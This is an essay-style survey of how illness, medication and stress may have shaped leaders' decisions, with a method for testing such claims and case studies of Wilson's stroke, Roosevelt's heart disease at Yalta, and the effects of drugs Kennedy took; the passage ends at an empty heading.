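# Illness, medication and stress in leaders' crisis decisions

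## What counts as impaired judgment, and how to tell whether it mattered

Presidents and prime ministers have often governed while seriously ill. Some have relied on strong medication, drunk heavily or gone for days with little sleep during a crisis. Woodrow Wilson had a disabling stroke in October 1919 and remained US president until 1921. Anthony Eden, who suffered recurrent fevers from a damaged bile duct, sent British forces to Egypt in 1956. The Shah of Iran was dying of cancer in 1978 as the revolution against him grew. Since the 1950s, doctors, historians and political scientists have argued over how far such conditions changed leaders' decisions. The answer affects how governments examine their leaders, what they tell the public and when they should hand power to someone else.

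It is hard to tell whether sickness or exhaustion caused a leader's bad decision, because healthy leaders also make bad decisions and sick ones have made very good ones. Impairment means a loss of a person's usual ability to take in information, weigh options or restrain impulses, whatever the cause. It is measured against the same person on a normal day. An ideal statesman would be the wrong standard because, as the war-studies scholar Lawrence Freedman (2011) points out in *Mental states and political decisions*, even well-balanced leaders work against the clock, with imperfect information, conflicting aims and inefficient organizations beneath them.

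### The steps of a decision

A high-stakes decision runs through roughly six steps, and different conditions interfere at different ones.

| Step | Where illness, drugs and stress can enter |
|---|---|
| Noticing that something needs attention | Brain damage, fever and sedatives can dull attention; stress can fix it on a single threat |
| Interpreting what it means | Pain and low mood can darken the reading of an opponent's motives; stimulants can make weak evidence feel convincing |
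| Generating options | Fatigue and stress can lead to premature closure, which is choosing before considering all the available options |
| Weighing the options | Alcohol and stimulants can make risks look smaller; a leader who expects to die soon may value the future differently |
| Choosing | Some conditions make people impulsive, while others make them put the choice off |
| Revising when the facts change | Brain disease and exhaustion can leave a person clinging to the first plan |

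In *Presidential Leadership, Illness, and Decision Making*, the political scientist Rose McDermott (2007) makes the strong claim that illness changes attention, the sense of time, mental capacity, judgment and emotion in specific and predictable ways. If she is right, a biographer who blames an illness for a decision should be able to say which step of the decision it impaired. For instance, a stroke in the right half of the brain can keep a patient from noticing the food on the left side of a tray, while stimulants can make someone reckless.

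Claims that illness impaired a leader's judgment are hard to check unless they name a particular condition and a particular step it affected. In *Invalid power*, a magazine article on sick statesmen, John Rowan Wilson (1969) described the sick man as depressive, touchy and prone to impulsive decisions. Other writers have blamed illness for passivity. If illness can account for both haste and delay, a general claim about it can be made to fit almost any decision.

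### Character, error and disagreement

Stubbornness and timidity are often lifelong traits, and a trait that came before the illness needs no medical explanation. Neville Chamberlain, Britain's prime minister at the outbreak of the Second World War, had two operations for an abdominal growth in 1940 and died that November. In 1958 the British doctor Hugh L'Etang asked whether the growth was already affecting him in late 1939, when Britain was at war but barely fighting. *Fitness For The Job* (1958), a newspaper report, quoted the suggestion. A columnist in The Spectator (1958) rejected it on the grounds that Chamberlain and his colleagues had behaved that way for years.

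David Owen, a neurologist who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a diagnosis on the border between character and illness, a "hubris syndrome" that leaders acquire by holding power and tend to lose when they leave it. They listed 14 behaviors, among them excessive self-confidence, contempt for others and restless, impulsive action. The diagnosis requires three, including at least one of five that are not among the criteria for established personality disorders. A change that comes with holding office would count as impairment. But Freedman asks how anyone decides when self-confidence has become "excessive". A more serious problem is that the list includes incompetence in the practical work of policy, and a diagnosis based partly on that incompetence cannot explain it.

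Ordinary error is more common than any syndrome. John F. Kennedy had Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, when he approved the disastrous landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Freedman attributes the mistake to ordinary causes, saying that the new president inherited a well-advanced plan and did not press the CIA and the military hard enough about it.

Disagreement with a policy is the hardest thing to separate from a judgment about health, even for professionals. In 1964 nearly 1,200 American psychiatrists told a magazine that Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically unfit for the office. Charles Kels recounts in *Political obfuscation and medical speculation* (2020) that Goldwater later retired as a respected elder statesman. The American Psychiatric Association later adopted a rule against giving professional opinions on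 people the psychiatrist has not examined. Ronald Reagan's critics ran a similar risk. In *Maladies and men at the top* (1996), a book review in Times Higher Education, Joseph Berke accepted that Reagan may have been forgetful but thought he was highly effective at lifting the country's mood, which was what voters had elected him to do. Berke wrote that ignoring that success and offering a diagnosis clouded a political value judgment.

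### The four-question test

A claim that a condition changed a decision has to survive four questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Was the condition present at the time? Medical records, test results and autopsies bear on this, and so do dated prescriptions. Dates matter a great deal with drugs, because a bottle prescribed in March reveals little about a decision in October unless someone noted the doses.
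2. Can the condition have such effects? The evidence comes from other people: patients with the same disease, or volunteers who took the same drug at a similar dose. Many illnesses fail here. The neurosurgeon Bert Park (1993), in *Ailing, Aging, Addicted*, gives the example of Mary, Queen of Scots, to whom writers have attributed at least half a dozen diseases, none of which anyone can link to her part in the English succession crises.
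3. Did the leader's behavior change? Diaries, letters and minutes from before, during and after the illness can answer this, with the leader's earlier conduct as the baseline. The best evidence is a change that begins with the condition and lifts with recovery. Minutes taken in the room are worth more than memoirs.
4. Would a healthy leader have chosen differently? The healthy leader here is the same person, with the same beliefs, advisers and information, minus the condition. No document can settle the matter, but some help: what the leader intended before falling ill, what the advisers recommended, what healthy colleagues were willing to support.

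The Suez war shows why the fourth question matters. The Spectator called it "unfair and ridiculous" to put all the blame on Eden's illness, because the cabinet was collectively responsible for the venture. If healthy ministers backed the same course, illness is not needed to explain it. But ministers defer to prime ministers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Freedman's account of the Shah covers all four questions. The Shah certainly had cancer. It could plausibly have affected him, more by changing what he wanted than by clouding his mind, because he worried about his legacy and did not want to be associated with a civil war. He handled the crisis poorly, wavering between opening up politics and crushing the protests and doing neither, and by the end of 1978 some observers suspected a physical and mental decline. But he had also made bad decisions for years while healthy,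 which weakens the case that he had changed. Freedman is openly unsure about the fourth question. A healthy Shah might have handled the revolt far better, but he may have had no good options left by then. It is fairly typical to have firm evidence on the first question and very little on the fourth.

### Diagnosing people from records

Retrospective diagnosis means diagnosing a historical person from records rather than an examination. The psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi, whose book on leaders and mental illness was reviewed by Reason (2012), looks for four kinds of evidence: symptoms, a family history of the illness, its course over a lifetime and signs that the person sought treatment. The list is sensible, but the record of such diagnoses is discouraging. According to *Past, present and imaginary*, a survey of the genre, more than 150 papers have proposed explanations for Vincent van Gogh's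 behavior without reaching agreement. Frédéric Chopin has received five diagnoses for his lungs and five for his mind since 1899. These followed fashions in medical research, and historians object that new diagnoses kept appearing without new evidence about Chopin. Some historians reject the whole practice. *Making Modern Migraine Medieval* quotes the historian Roger Cooter, who called it "inherently condescending" toward the past.

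The neurologist Osamu Muramoto (2014), in *Retrospective diagnosis of a famous historical figure*, defends a modest version. Doctors do not reach certainty with living patients either, he argues. They hold a hypothesis and revise it as evidence comes in, and the revision follows Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a sign appears in people who have a disease, divided by the rate at which it appears in people who do not. Suppose a biographer starts with a one-in-five chance that a leader had a certain brain disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The biographer then finds a diary recording a symptom that is four times as common in people with the disease as in everyone else. The odds become 4 to 4, an even chance. Much of the evidence in political biographies has a ratio close to one, so it barely changes the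 odds. A diary entry saying that the leader was short-tempered during a war is weak evidence of this kind, because healthy leaders are short-tempered in wars too.

Muramoto advises naming a pattern of symptoms without specifying the underlying disease, unless there is good reason to. One of the diagnoses proposed for Chopin, for example, requires a blood test that nobody can now perform. To support this approach, Muramoto cites a study in which clinicians reached the right diagnosis more than 80% of the time from the patient's history alone. That figure slightly overstates how well biographers could do, because a clinician taking a history can ask the patient more questions.

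Park adds that writers should consider common diseases before rare ones and should not repeat a predecessor's diagnosis without checking it. Above all, they should avoid "medical reductionism", which means treating disease as the main force behind a leader's conduct. He is scathing about attempts to explain Waterloo by Napoleon's hemorrhoids. Park had broken some of these rules himself. In his first book, published in 1986, he argued that Hitler had temporal lobe epilepsy, but he withdrew his support for that diagnosis in 1993.

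The difficulty usually starts with the third question. For most twentieth-century leaders, the diagnosis is easier to establish. Churchill's doctor, for example, kept a diary, and the editors of Wilson's papers found new medical evidence decades after his death.

### Hindsight and unreliable witnesses

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well than when it turns out badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a later replication study, notes that a fair judge would use only the information available to the decision-maker at the time. Freedman considers Margaret Thatcher's decision to fight for the Falkland Islands in 1982 an enormous gamble. It paid off, but he suggests that if it had failed, her recklessness would still be a subject of great debate.

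Outcome bias also affects which cases writers study. They look for illness after failures and seldom after successes. L'Etang's 1958 examples included Wilson at the Paris peace conference, Chamberlain in the first months of the war, Franklin Roosevelt at the Yalta conference of 1945 and Stafford Cripps at the devaluation of the pound in 1949. All four men's decisions had many critics. Such a list cannot show that illness causes failure, because leaders tend to be old and so are often ill. If half of all leaders had a serious illness, about half of all political disasters would happen under a sick leader even if illness had no effect. A proper comparison needs four counts: sick leaders who failed, sick leaders who succeeded, healthy leaders who failed and healthy leaders who succeeded. Case studies mostly provide the first, and researchers use statistical studies to try to estimate the other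 three.

Some sick leaders succeeded, which is a reason for caution in linking illness to poor decisions. Kels notes that historians now rank many of the sickest American presidents among the best. The *Manchester Guardian*, quoted in *Fitness For The Job*, made a similar point in 1958 when it argued against a rival newspaper's proposal for regular medical checks on British ministers. It said such checks might have deprived the world of Roosevelt in his great years, though it agreed that the world was suffering from the illnesses of President Eisenhower and Eden.

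The witnesses are a further problem because nearly all of them had a reputation to protect. Thomas Eagleton, briefly a candidate for US vice president in 1972, had passed off a hospital stay for severe depression as a "gastric disturbance". Ray Stannard Baker wrote a multivolume life of Wilson and left out the president's high blood pressure and diseased brain arteries. The historian Arthur Link, in his foreword to Park's book, says that Baker knew of them and may have thought it bad taste to discuss them. Other witnesses gain by exaggerating an illness. A colleague who supported a failed policy has a motive to remember that the man in charge was unwell. Political enemies are no more reliable, and Berke complained that L'Etang relied on them.

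### How the literature developed

The recent illnesses of Eden and President Eisenhower prompted an article by L'Etang, an expert in industrial health, which the British medical journal *The Practitioner* published in January 1958. He argued that some of the politicians whom the public blamed for failing to stop the dictators were "sick men rather than sinners". He conceded that how much their illnesses had affected them was a matter of opinion, but said the effect was undoubtedly significant. The *Daily Express* wanted a panel of specialists to examine cabinet ministers every six months. The *Spectator* objected that illness was becoming an alibi for whole governments, and its response has proved more durable.

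L'Etang expanded the argument into three books, which Mark Allen's *Obituary* (1996) dates to 1969, 1980 and 1995. Reviewers found the stories alarming but were less sure of the remedy. Wilson, reviewing the first book, said that nobody had worked out who should judge a leader's fitness or by what criteria. As a warning, he cited Byzantium, where custom required an emperor to have no physical blemish, so emperors took care to promote eunuchs, who could not replace them. Berke lost patience with the last book. He wrote that L'Etang set an illness beside a disaster and inferred that one had caused the other, while saying almost nothing about the advisers who helped make the decisions.

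American writers used better records and took more interest in institutions. Park, a neurosurgeon, applied his knowledge of the brain in two books, and Link recruited him to advise on the edition of Wilson's papers. In *Hidden Illness in the White House* (1988), Kenneth Crispell and Carlos Gomez judged the system for handling a president's incapacity woefully inadequate. In *When Illness Strikes the Leader* (1993), Jerrold Post and Robert Robins argued that where no clear rule of succession exists, an ailing leader and his inner circle come to depend on each other for survival, as a "captive king" and a captive court. Their account helps explain why an impaired leader stays in office, which is a separate matter from whether the impairment changes policy.

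McDermott took up that second matter. According to Andrea Estrada (2008), in *New Book by UCSB Scholar Examines Presidential Illness and Decision Making*, Post and Robins had concentrated on domestic politics. McDermott wanted to know how illness affected foreign policy. Her four cases are Wilson and the League of Nations, Roosevelt and the Pacific war, Kennedy at the Vienna summit of 1961, and Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia. She improved on L'Etang by tying each condition to particular mental changes. The selection problem remains, since all four men were unwell and all four episodes have many critics.

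Owen's *In Sickness and in Power* (2008) covered a century of leaders and brought hubris syndrome to a wide readership. Steven Sharfstein (2009) observed in a psychiatric journal's review of the book that the line between hubris and illness is hard to draw at the time but often quite clear in retrospect. Baron and Hershey's findings are a reason to distrust that later clarity, and the people who must act on a leader's condition do not have it anyway. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues (2025) report in *Mental incapacity in high office* that psychiatric information about leaders has typically emerged only afterwards or unofficially, if it has been corroborated at all, and that many democracies still have no clear standard for measuring fitness to govern.

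## How disease affects judgment: Wilson and Roosevelt

Woodrow Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt both led the United States at the end of a world war while suffering from arterial disease. How their illness affected their decisions is disputed, although doctors examined both men closely and nobody doubts that they were gravely ill. Part of the answer is medical, because diseases reach the brain by different routes and at different speeds, and some keep patients from noticing that they are ill.

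### How illness changes thinking

A stroke kills brain tissue, usually because a clot blocks an artery. The effects appear within minutes and depend on which part of the brain is damaged. A large stroke in the left half usually impairs speech, which visitors will almost certainly notice. A large stroke in the right half paralyzes the left side of the body but generally spares speech, so the patient may still sound like himself. It can also narrow attention and make it harder to control emotions, read other people or notice one's own mistakes.

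Some patients with strokes on the right side of the brain do not know that they are paralyzed. If a doctor asks them to lift the affected arm, they may insist that they have lifted it. Neurologists call this anosognosia. It often fades within weeks, though some patients underestimate their difficulties for much longer. In *The Anosognosic's Dilemma*, the filmmaker Errol Morris (2010) describes it as a condition in which a disabled person seems unaware of the disability or denies it. An observer would struggle to tell whether brain damage has left a patient unable to detect the problem or the patient has detected it and is too proud to admit it.

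Over years, high blood pressure thickens and narrows the small arteries deep in the brain, and tiny patches of tissue die without a noticeable attack. Thinking slows, and planning often suffers before memory does. Patients tend to blame age or overwork, and relatives may notice the change first. Park adds that this decline can bring out less attractive personality traits, even in people who have had no obvious stroke.

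If the heart also begins to fail, it pumps less blood and fluid backs up into the lungs, so the brain may receive too little oxygen. The patient becomes tired, forgetful and inattentive. Heart failure can worsen over days or weeks. Its mental effects vary from day to day and may partly improve with treatment. Patients notice shortness of breath more readily than they notice that they have stopped following a conversation.

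Infection affects judgment faster. An ordinary fever slows reactions and impairs concentration within hours, and the patient knows it. A severe infection can cause delirium, which is confusion that develops over hours or days and comes and goes. Some delirious patients are agitated, but others are only drowsy and slow, which colleagues can mistake for tiredness. Few recognize that they are delirious. Recurrent fevers like Eden's make a leader's fitness hard to judge because it may change within days.

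The after-effects of an infection are easy to overstate. Wilson caught influenza during the Paris peace conference in the spring of 1919 and spent five days in bed. The history writer Christopher Klein reports that Wilson gave up most of his program for the peace when he returned to the talks, and quotes Irwin Hoover, the White House chief usher, who recalled that Wilson "was never the same" afterwards. Park had also once described a seriously ill Wilson giving way to the French premier, Georges Clemenceau, but he revised this account in 1993 after concluding that Wilson's work in Paris showed little sign of neurological decline.

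Chronic pain affects thinking mostly by competing for attention and disrupting sleep. Over weeks and months, concentration worsens, patience shortens and mood often sinks. Patients know they are in pain but may not realize how much effort they spend ignoring it, and painkillers have effects of their own. Even brief pain can be mistaken for mental decline. In August 1944, Roosevelt gave a halting, rambling speech from the deck of a warship at Bremerton, Washington, and one of his speechwriters thought he had lost his touch. Michael Autenrieth's *The Dying President* (2021), a National Park Service history, reports that Roosevelt had lost almost 20 pounds, so his leg braces no longer fitted and dug into him. It also reports that the ship was rocking and that, about ten minutes into the speech, he felt severe chest pain that spread to both shoulders.

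### Wilson's stroke and the closed door

*Woodrow Wilson's hidden stroke of 1919* (Menger, Storey and colleagues, 2015) lists probable earlier strokes in 1896, 1906 and 1913. In September 1919 Wilson was crossing the country by train to win support for the League of Nations, the new international organization whose charter was part of the Treaty of Versailles. He collapsed at Pueblo, Colorado, on September 25 and returned to Washington with a constant headache. On October 2 his wife, Edith, found him on the floor of a White House bathroom.

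The next day the neurologist Francis Dercum recorded complete paralysis of Wilson's left arm and leg and weakness on the left side of his face. On October 4 an eye specialist found that Wilson had lost vision to the left. These signs fit a large stroke in the right half of the brain. Wilson could still speak. He had already lost sight in his left eye in 1906, and *Stricken Before Election* (Barr and Pappas, 2022) describes him as left with only partial vision in the right one. In mid-October he developed an acute prostate infection. This would normally have called for surgery almost at once, but his doctors judged him too ill.

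Edith Wilson and Cary Grayson, who was the president's doctor and close friend, let almost nobody see him. Newspapers reported that he had neurasthenia, a loose term of the period for nervous exhaustion. Hektoen International (2026), a medical humanities journal, describes this as an attempt to conceal the strokes. At a cabinet meeting on October 6, Secretary of State Robert Lansing asked whether Wilson's mind was clear. Grayson answered that it was clear and very active, and that the president was annoyed that the cabinet had met. Grayson refused to sign a statement of disability, and the Constitution did not specify who could overrule him.

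For the next 17 months nearly every message to or from the president went through Edith. She later said that she had never made a single decision on public affairs, but she did choose which matters reached him. Other people wrote at least one document that went out in Wilson's name. His secretary, Joseph Tumulty, and the secretary of agriculture, David Houston, drafted the October 1919 veto of the Volstead Act, the law that enforced Prohibition. Menger and colleagues note that the veto matched Wilson's known views, but the fact that others drafted it is a reason not to treat every paper from that autumn as evidence of his state of mind.

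It is unclear how well Wilson understood his condition. In 1920, still disabled, he expected the Democrats to nominate him for a third term, which looks like anosognosia. But Grayson had hidden the severity of the stroke from him too, and Wilson had been resisting medical advice for years. When two doctors told him to slow down in 1906, he consulted a third, who allowed him to return to full work after a short rest. According to University of Arizona Libraries, the psychiatrist Edwin Weinstein described him as already in denial about his arteries in 1915. However, the Star Tribune's *Wilson's stroke shows stakes of secrets about presidential health* reports that he considered handing over the office if he was only half-efficient, and that Grayson talked him out of it. This suggests he was at least partly aware of his disability.

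### Did the stroke harden him?

The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Many Republicans would accept it only with reservations, formal statements limiting what the United States was agreeing to. The most important concerned Article X, under which League members promised to protect one another's territory. Wilson told Democrats to reject the treaty in that form. It failed in November 1919 and again on March 19, 1920, when 49 senators voted for the treaty with reservations and 35 voted against. Twenty-three of the 35 were Democrats, and the treaty would have passed if seven of them had switched sides. Edith Wilson later wrote that she begged her husband to accept the reservations and that he refused, which suggests the decision was his own.

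Weinstein blamed Wilson's conduct on strokes, and Link and Park agreed. Park argues that disease dulled Wilson's judgment and memory while strengthening his self-righteousness and intellectual arrogance. He relies on the edition of Wilson's papers for 1919 and 1920, which he believes documents a decline in both private behavior and official conduct. The medical part of the argument is sound, since a large right-sided stroke can make a person rigid and poor at judging others. McDermott (2007), in *The Exacerbation of Personality*, also presents the illness as exaggerating existing traits that contributed to the defeat. This account is plausible but hard to test, because a biographer can count Wilson's earlier stubbornness as support for it, when that stubbornness might equally be evidence that the stroke changed nothing.

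Alexander and Juliette George had offered a rival explanation in 1956. They traced Wilson's refusal to yield to inner conflicts that began in childhood with a strict father. The same pattern seemed to appear when he was president of Princeton University, where he lost a bitter dispute with officials. The Princeton years are hard to use as a comparison, though, because Wilson had a suspected stroke in 1906, a year of conflict there. A Wilson historian told Statecraft, an interview series, that most biographers think Weinstein diagnosed too many strokes. If they are right, Wilson was already refusing to bend at Princeton while he was healthy. But if Weinstein was right, Wilson had brain disease from the age of about 40, and no part of his political career shows how he behaved without it.

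Wilson's position on the treaty also changed less than the hardening theory would predict. Before leaving on his tour, he privately gave Senator Gilbert Hitchcock, who led the Democrats in the treaty fight, four statements of interpretation that he could accept. After the stroke he remained willing to accept interpretations but not the Republican reservations. He had also chosen the tour as a way to bypass the senators while he was still well enough to negotiate with them in person.

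On the four-question test, Wilson's condition is certain and can have the effects that Weinstein and Park describe. His behavior clearly changed in one respect, as he stopped dealing with people. The evidence that his terms hardened is weaker. A healthy Wilson might have held to the same terms and still won more votes, since he could have met wavering senators and heard how the count stood. He did very little of that between October and March. The stroke could have damaged his cause without altering his character, because it confined him to bed while two loyal people controlled who saw him. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for a change in personality, although nobody can show that he would have bargained if he had had the chance.

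### Roosevelt's heart

There are more measurements for Roosevelt than for Wilson. Howard Bruenn, a Navy cardiologist, examined Roosevelt at Bethesda Naval Hospital on March 27, 1944, after Roosevelt's daughter Anna pressed for a full checkup. Bruenn found an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and skin tinted blue from lack of oxygen. He diagnosed high blood pressure, heart failure and acute bronchitis. Richard Singer's *F.D.R.’s Fatal Stroke, Mortality in Severe Hypertension, 1944-45* summarizes Bruenn's notes and the older readings in the hospital chart. Barr and Pappas add the reading for November 1944.

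| Date | Blood pressure |
|---|---|
| 1935 | 136/78 |
| 1937 | 162/98 |
| 1940 | 178/88 |
| February 1941 | 188/105 |
| March 27, 1944 | 186/108 |
| November 27, 1944 | 260/150 |
| April 12, 1945, after the fatal stroke began | above 300/190 |

In a blood pressure reading, the higher number is the pressure as the heart beats and the lower one is the pressure between beats. A normal reading is around 120/80. A standard textbook of 1943 already counted anything consistently above 160/90 as high, but doctors had no effective drugs to lower it. Digitalis, which strengthens the heartbeat, removed Roosevelt's signs of heart failure, but his blood pressure stayed high, averaging 209/100 over more than a hundred readings between late March and early June.

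In July 1944 the Boston surgeon Frank Lahey, whom the Navy had brought in as a consultant, warned Ross McIntire, the president's chief doctor, that he did not believe Roosevelt had "the physical capacity to complete a term" if he won again, according to a memo quoted in Sherwyn Warren's *F.D.R., Dr. Bruenn, Etc*. Lahey was right, and Roosevelt died less than three months into the new term. But Lahey was predicting that Roosevelt's heart would fail, and in the quoted words he gave no opinion on the president's mind.

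The doctors cut Roosevelt's working hours. In *The Dying President* (1998), the historian Robert Ferrell argued that Roosevelt could work at most four hours a day and was too sick to have stayed in office. According to the bookseller Powell's summary of the book, important decisions came late or turned out badly. Ferrell's criticisms cover China, French rule in Vietnam and the possible prolonging of the war and the Holocaust. He also cites Roosevelt's brief support for the Morgenthau Plan, which would have stripped Germany of its heavy industry.

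Roosevelt's four-hour workday was a real loss of capacity in a world war and could easily have left papers unread, but linking his illness to particular errors is much harder. Winston Churchill also initialed the Morgenthau Plan, so a president with a healthy heart could have approved it too. Roosevelt's strength also varied. On October 21, 1944, he toured New York in an open car for four hours in pouring rain, then gave a foreign policy address that evening. Bruenn found that his blood pressure was, if anything, lower after the campaign than before it.

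### Was he fit to negotiate at Yalta?

Roosevelt met Churchill and Joseph Stalin at Yalta, in Crimea, from February 4 to 11, 1945. In photographs of the conference, he looks about 20 years older than he was. Charles Bohlen, his interpreter, wrote that "our leader was ill, but he was effective", and Admiral William Leahy thought Roosevelt's personality had dominated the discussions. Both men belonged to the American delegation and had an interest in defending its work.

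Bruenn, who went to Yalta with Roosevelt, maintained that the president was always mentally competent and never had small strokes. His account carries weight because McIntire is widely thought to have destroyed the official medical records. But it was not neutral. History News Network's *How Much Confidence Should We Have in the Doctor's Account* reports that Bruenn wrote his 1970 article at the urging of Anna and her husband, who were angry at claims that Roosevelt had given away Eastern Europe because his mind was clouded. They reviewed the drafts, and Anna wrote the last two paragraphs.

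The neurologist Steven Lomazow takes the opposite view in History News Network's *The Truth About "The Sick Man At Yalta"*. He holds that Roosevelt had a malignant brain tumor and frequent seizures in which he lost awareness for seconds or minutes. His most dramatic evidence for the seizures is a reporter's 1948 memo relaying a doctor's account of what Anna had told him. The memo describes small hemorrhages, which Lomazow reinterprets as seizures. He cites other witnesses to moments of blankness, but exhaustion or poor oxygen supply could have caused some of these. Bruenn flatly denied in Time's *Medicine* that Roosevelt had cancer.

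Even Lomazow does not blame Roosevelt's illness for the loss of Eastern Europe. He points out that the three leaders had settled Poland's eastern border at Tehran in 1943, and that Stalin had recognized his own Polish government before Yalta. The military situation mattered more. When the conference opened, the Soviet army held Romania, Bulgaria and nearly all of Poland, and its leading units were about 40 miles from Berlin, while the Americans and British had not yet crossed the Rhine. A healthy president could have refused to sign the declarations on Eastern Europe, but he could not have forced Soviet troops out without threatening war against an ally whose help he still wanted against Japan. According to a review in The Washington Times (2016), Joseph Lelyveld's book on Roosevelt's last months also rejects the charge that Roosevelt gave the region away.

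The secret terms on China are better evidence of impairment. On the afternoon of February 8, in a private meeting of about half an hour, Roosevelt agreed to Stalin's conditions for entering the war against Japan. They included the Kuril Islands, a naval base at Port Arthur and a share in Manchuria's railways. The base and the railways were on Chinese soil, and nobody had consulted the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek. In 1943 Stalin had promised to join the war without asking for anything in return. Robert Sherwood, a loyal supporter who defended most of what Roosevelt did at Yalta, believed that Roosevelt made this concession only because he was tired out.

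That same evening Bruenn detected a pulse in which every second beat was weaker, a sign of a badly strained heart. According to *The President's Vital Signs* (Sobocinski, 2015), Bruenn made Roosevelt cut back his activities for a day, and the sign disappeared. The timing suggests that illness may have affected the agreement, but General George Marshall and the other American military chiefs, who were not ill, strongly wanted Soviet help and consented to the agreement. Roosevelt had also discussed Soviet access to the Manchurian port of Dairen at Tehran, four months before Bruenn first examined him. A healthier Roosevelt might have haggled over the terms or told Chiang sooner, but he would probably have made a similar agreement.

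The signs of mental decline are clearer after Yalta. General Albert Wedemeyer, who visited in March, found Roosevelt in a daze and had to repeat himself several times. On April 11 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau noticed that Roosevelt's memory was bad and that he kept confusing names. Yet on March 1, before either meeting, Roosevelt had addressed Congress for almost an hour, and Labor Secretary Frances Perkins thought he looked and sounded healthy. His condition varied so much that a bad day in March or April is weak evidence of his mental state on February 8.

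Ferrell's most convincing charge is that Roosevelt, given his state of health, was reckless to leave his vice president so ignorant, and it does not depend on how clearly Roosevelt was thinking. Harry Truman became president on April 12 without ever having been briefed on the conduct of the war, foreign relations or the project to build an atomic bomb. But Roosevelt may not have known how ill he was. Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* of Lelyveld's work describes a man whose failing health was to a considerable extent a secret from himself, and Bruenn said that Roosevelt never asked about his condition or his medicines. Roosevelt had also been secretive long before he was sick, and liked to give each assistant only part of a task so that he alone would know the whole.

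## How medication affects judgment: Kennedy's treatment

When John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, doctors had far more drugs to prescribe than Roosevelt's doctors had. They could offer synthetic hormones, tranquilizers, stimulants and strong painkillers, and Kennedy took all four kinds at one time or another. Drugs make the four-question test harder to apply because both a medicine and the pain or hormone deficiency it treats can impair a president. Timing also matters, since a drug that sharpens attention at noon may leave the same person flat and irritable by evening.

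### Stimulants

Amphetamine and methylphenidate (Ritalin) raise the levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemical messengers involved in motivation and alertness. People take them to stay awake and keep working. The review *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* describes research in which methylphenidate made monotonous tasks, such as mathematical exercises, more interesting to students. Both drugs also help healthy people remember what they have learned, according to *The impact of neuroscience on society*. Users sleep badly but tend to feel confident and talkative, and some become impulsive. As the drug wears off, tiredness and low mood set in, which tempts users to take more. Heavy use can lead to paranoia.

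However, confidence is a poor guide to performance. In a double-blind trial reported in *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 a different capsule on each of four visits. The capsules contained 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine), 200 mg of modafinil (a wakefulness drug) or an inactive powder. Ninety minutes later, the volunteers began eight puzzles, attempting each one twice. The puzzles had 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and the volunteers had four minutes to find the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. Such problems call for a systematic search rather than guessing.

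The volunteers found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But the average value of their answers fell slightly on the drugs, even though they worked harder. Dextroamphetamine added about 19 seconds and seven moves to each attempt, and methylphenidate added about 29 seconds and six moves. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and not statistically significant. Each move gained less value on the drugs, a loss equivalent to making the puzzle about 1.5 points harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4. The volunteers' first full selection also had less in common with the best one, which suggests they were searching more randomly. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to improve.

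A president on stimulants might therefore work through papers late into the night, feel thorough, and still search badly for options. The trial does not show that this happens to presidents. Its volunteers were young and healthy and took single doses by mouth, which act more slowly than an injection. An exhausted person also has more to gain from a stimulant than a rested student does, and a summit is very different from a puzzle with one correct answer.

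### Sedatives and opioids

Barbiturates, the standard sleeping pills of the period, slow activity throughout the brain. They bring on sleep but leave many people groggy the next morning. Smaller doses relieve anxiety and, like alcohol, can lower inhibitions. Some barbiturates, such as the phenobarbital Kennedy took for his bowels, stay in the body for days. Stopping suddenly after weeks of regular use can cause anxiety, sleeplessness and even seizures.

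Opioids such as codeine, Demerol and methadone dull pain and the distress it causes. The patient usually feels calm and drowsy, and may worry too little about a real problem. Opioids are less likely than stimulants to make someone reckless. When a short-acting opioid wears off, the pain returns, often with restlessness and irritability. People on a steady dose get used to much of the drowsiness, so an unaccustomed dose just before a meeting can cloud judgment more than the same dose taken every day.

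Combining these drugs makes their effects harder to predict. Opioids and barbiturates deepen each other's sedation and together can stop a person's breathing. Stimulants and barbiturates mask each other's effects without canceling them, so someone may feel alert while still reacting slowly. They can also lead to a cycle of taking a barbiturate to sleep after a stimulant, waking up groggy and taking another stimulant. Anthony Eden took a pill that contained both a stimulant and a barbiturate.

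### Corticosteroids

Cortisol, which the adrenal glands produce, helps the body maintain its blood sugar and blood pressure and respond to stress. Corticosteroids replace or imitate it. A patient whose adrenal glands have failed needs only enough to reach normal levels, and at that dose the drugs usually have little effect on the mind. Doctors treat inflammation with much larger doses, which can cause sleeplessness, irritability, elation or depression, sometimes within three days. Stopping suddenly after long use can leave a patient exhausted, in low spirits and dangerously short of cortisol.

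The best-known evidence on dose is a 1972 study by the Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program, which monitored patients for adverse drug reactions. The study followed 718 people taking prednisone, a synthetic corticosteroid. *Four Case Reports of Acute Psychosis Secondary to Low Doses of Prednisone/Prednisolone* says the study found a strong relationship between dose and acute psychiatric reactions, and adds that researchers have found a greater risk in patients taking 40 mg a day. The drug may not explain the whole pattern, because the doses were not assigned at random. Sicker patients tend to receive more prednisone, and severe illness can itself disturb the mind.

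Estimates of how often these reactions occur range from 2% to 60% of treated patients across studies, with 5% to 18% the usual estimate, according to *Molecular, Pathophysiological, and Clinical Aspects of Corticosteroid-Induced Neuropsychiatric Effects*, a 2024 review. Mild effects are much more common than severe ones. In one study covered by *Corticosteroid-induced manic and/or psychotic symptoms*, 72% of patients had insomnia, about 15% had mania and about 4% had psychosis. Insomnia may matter most for a leader in a crisis, because it is so common and the people around the leader are unlikely to recognize it as a drug effect.

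### The danger of leaving a condition untreated

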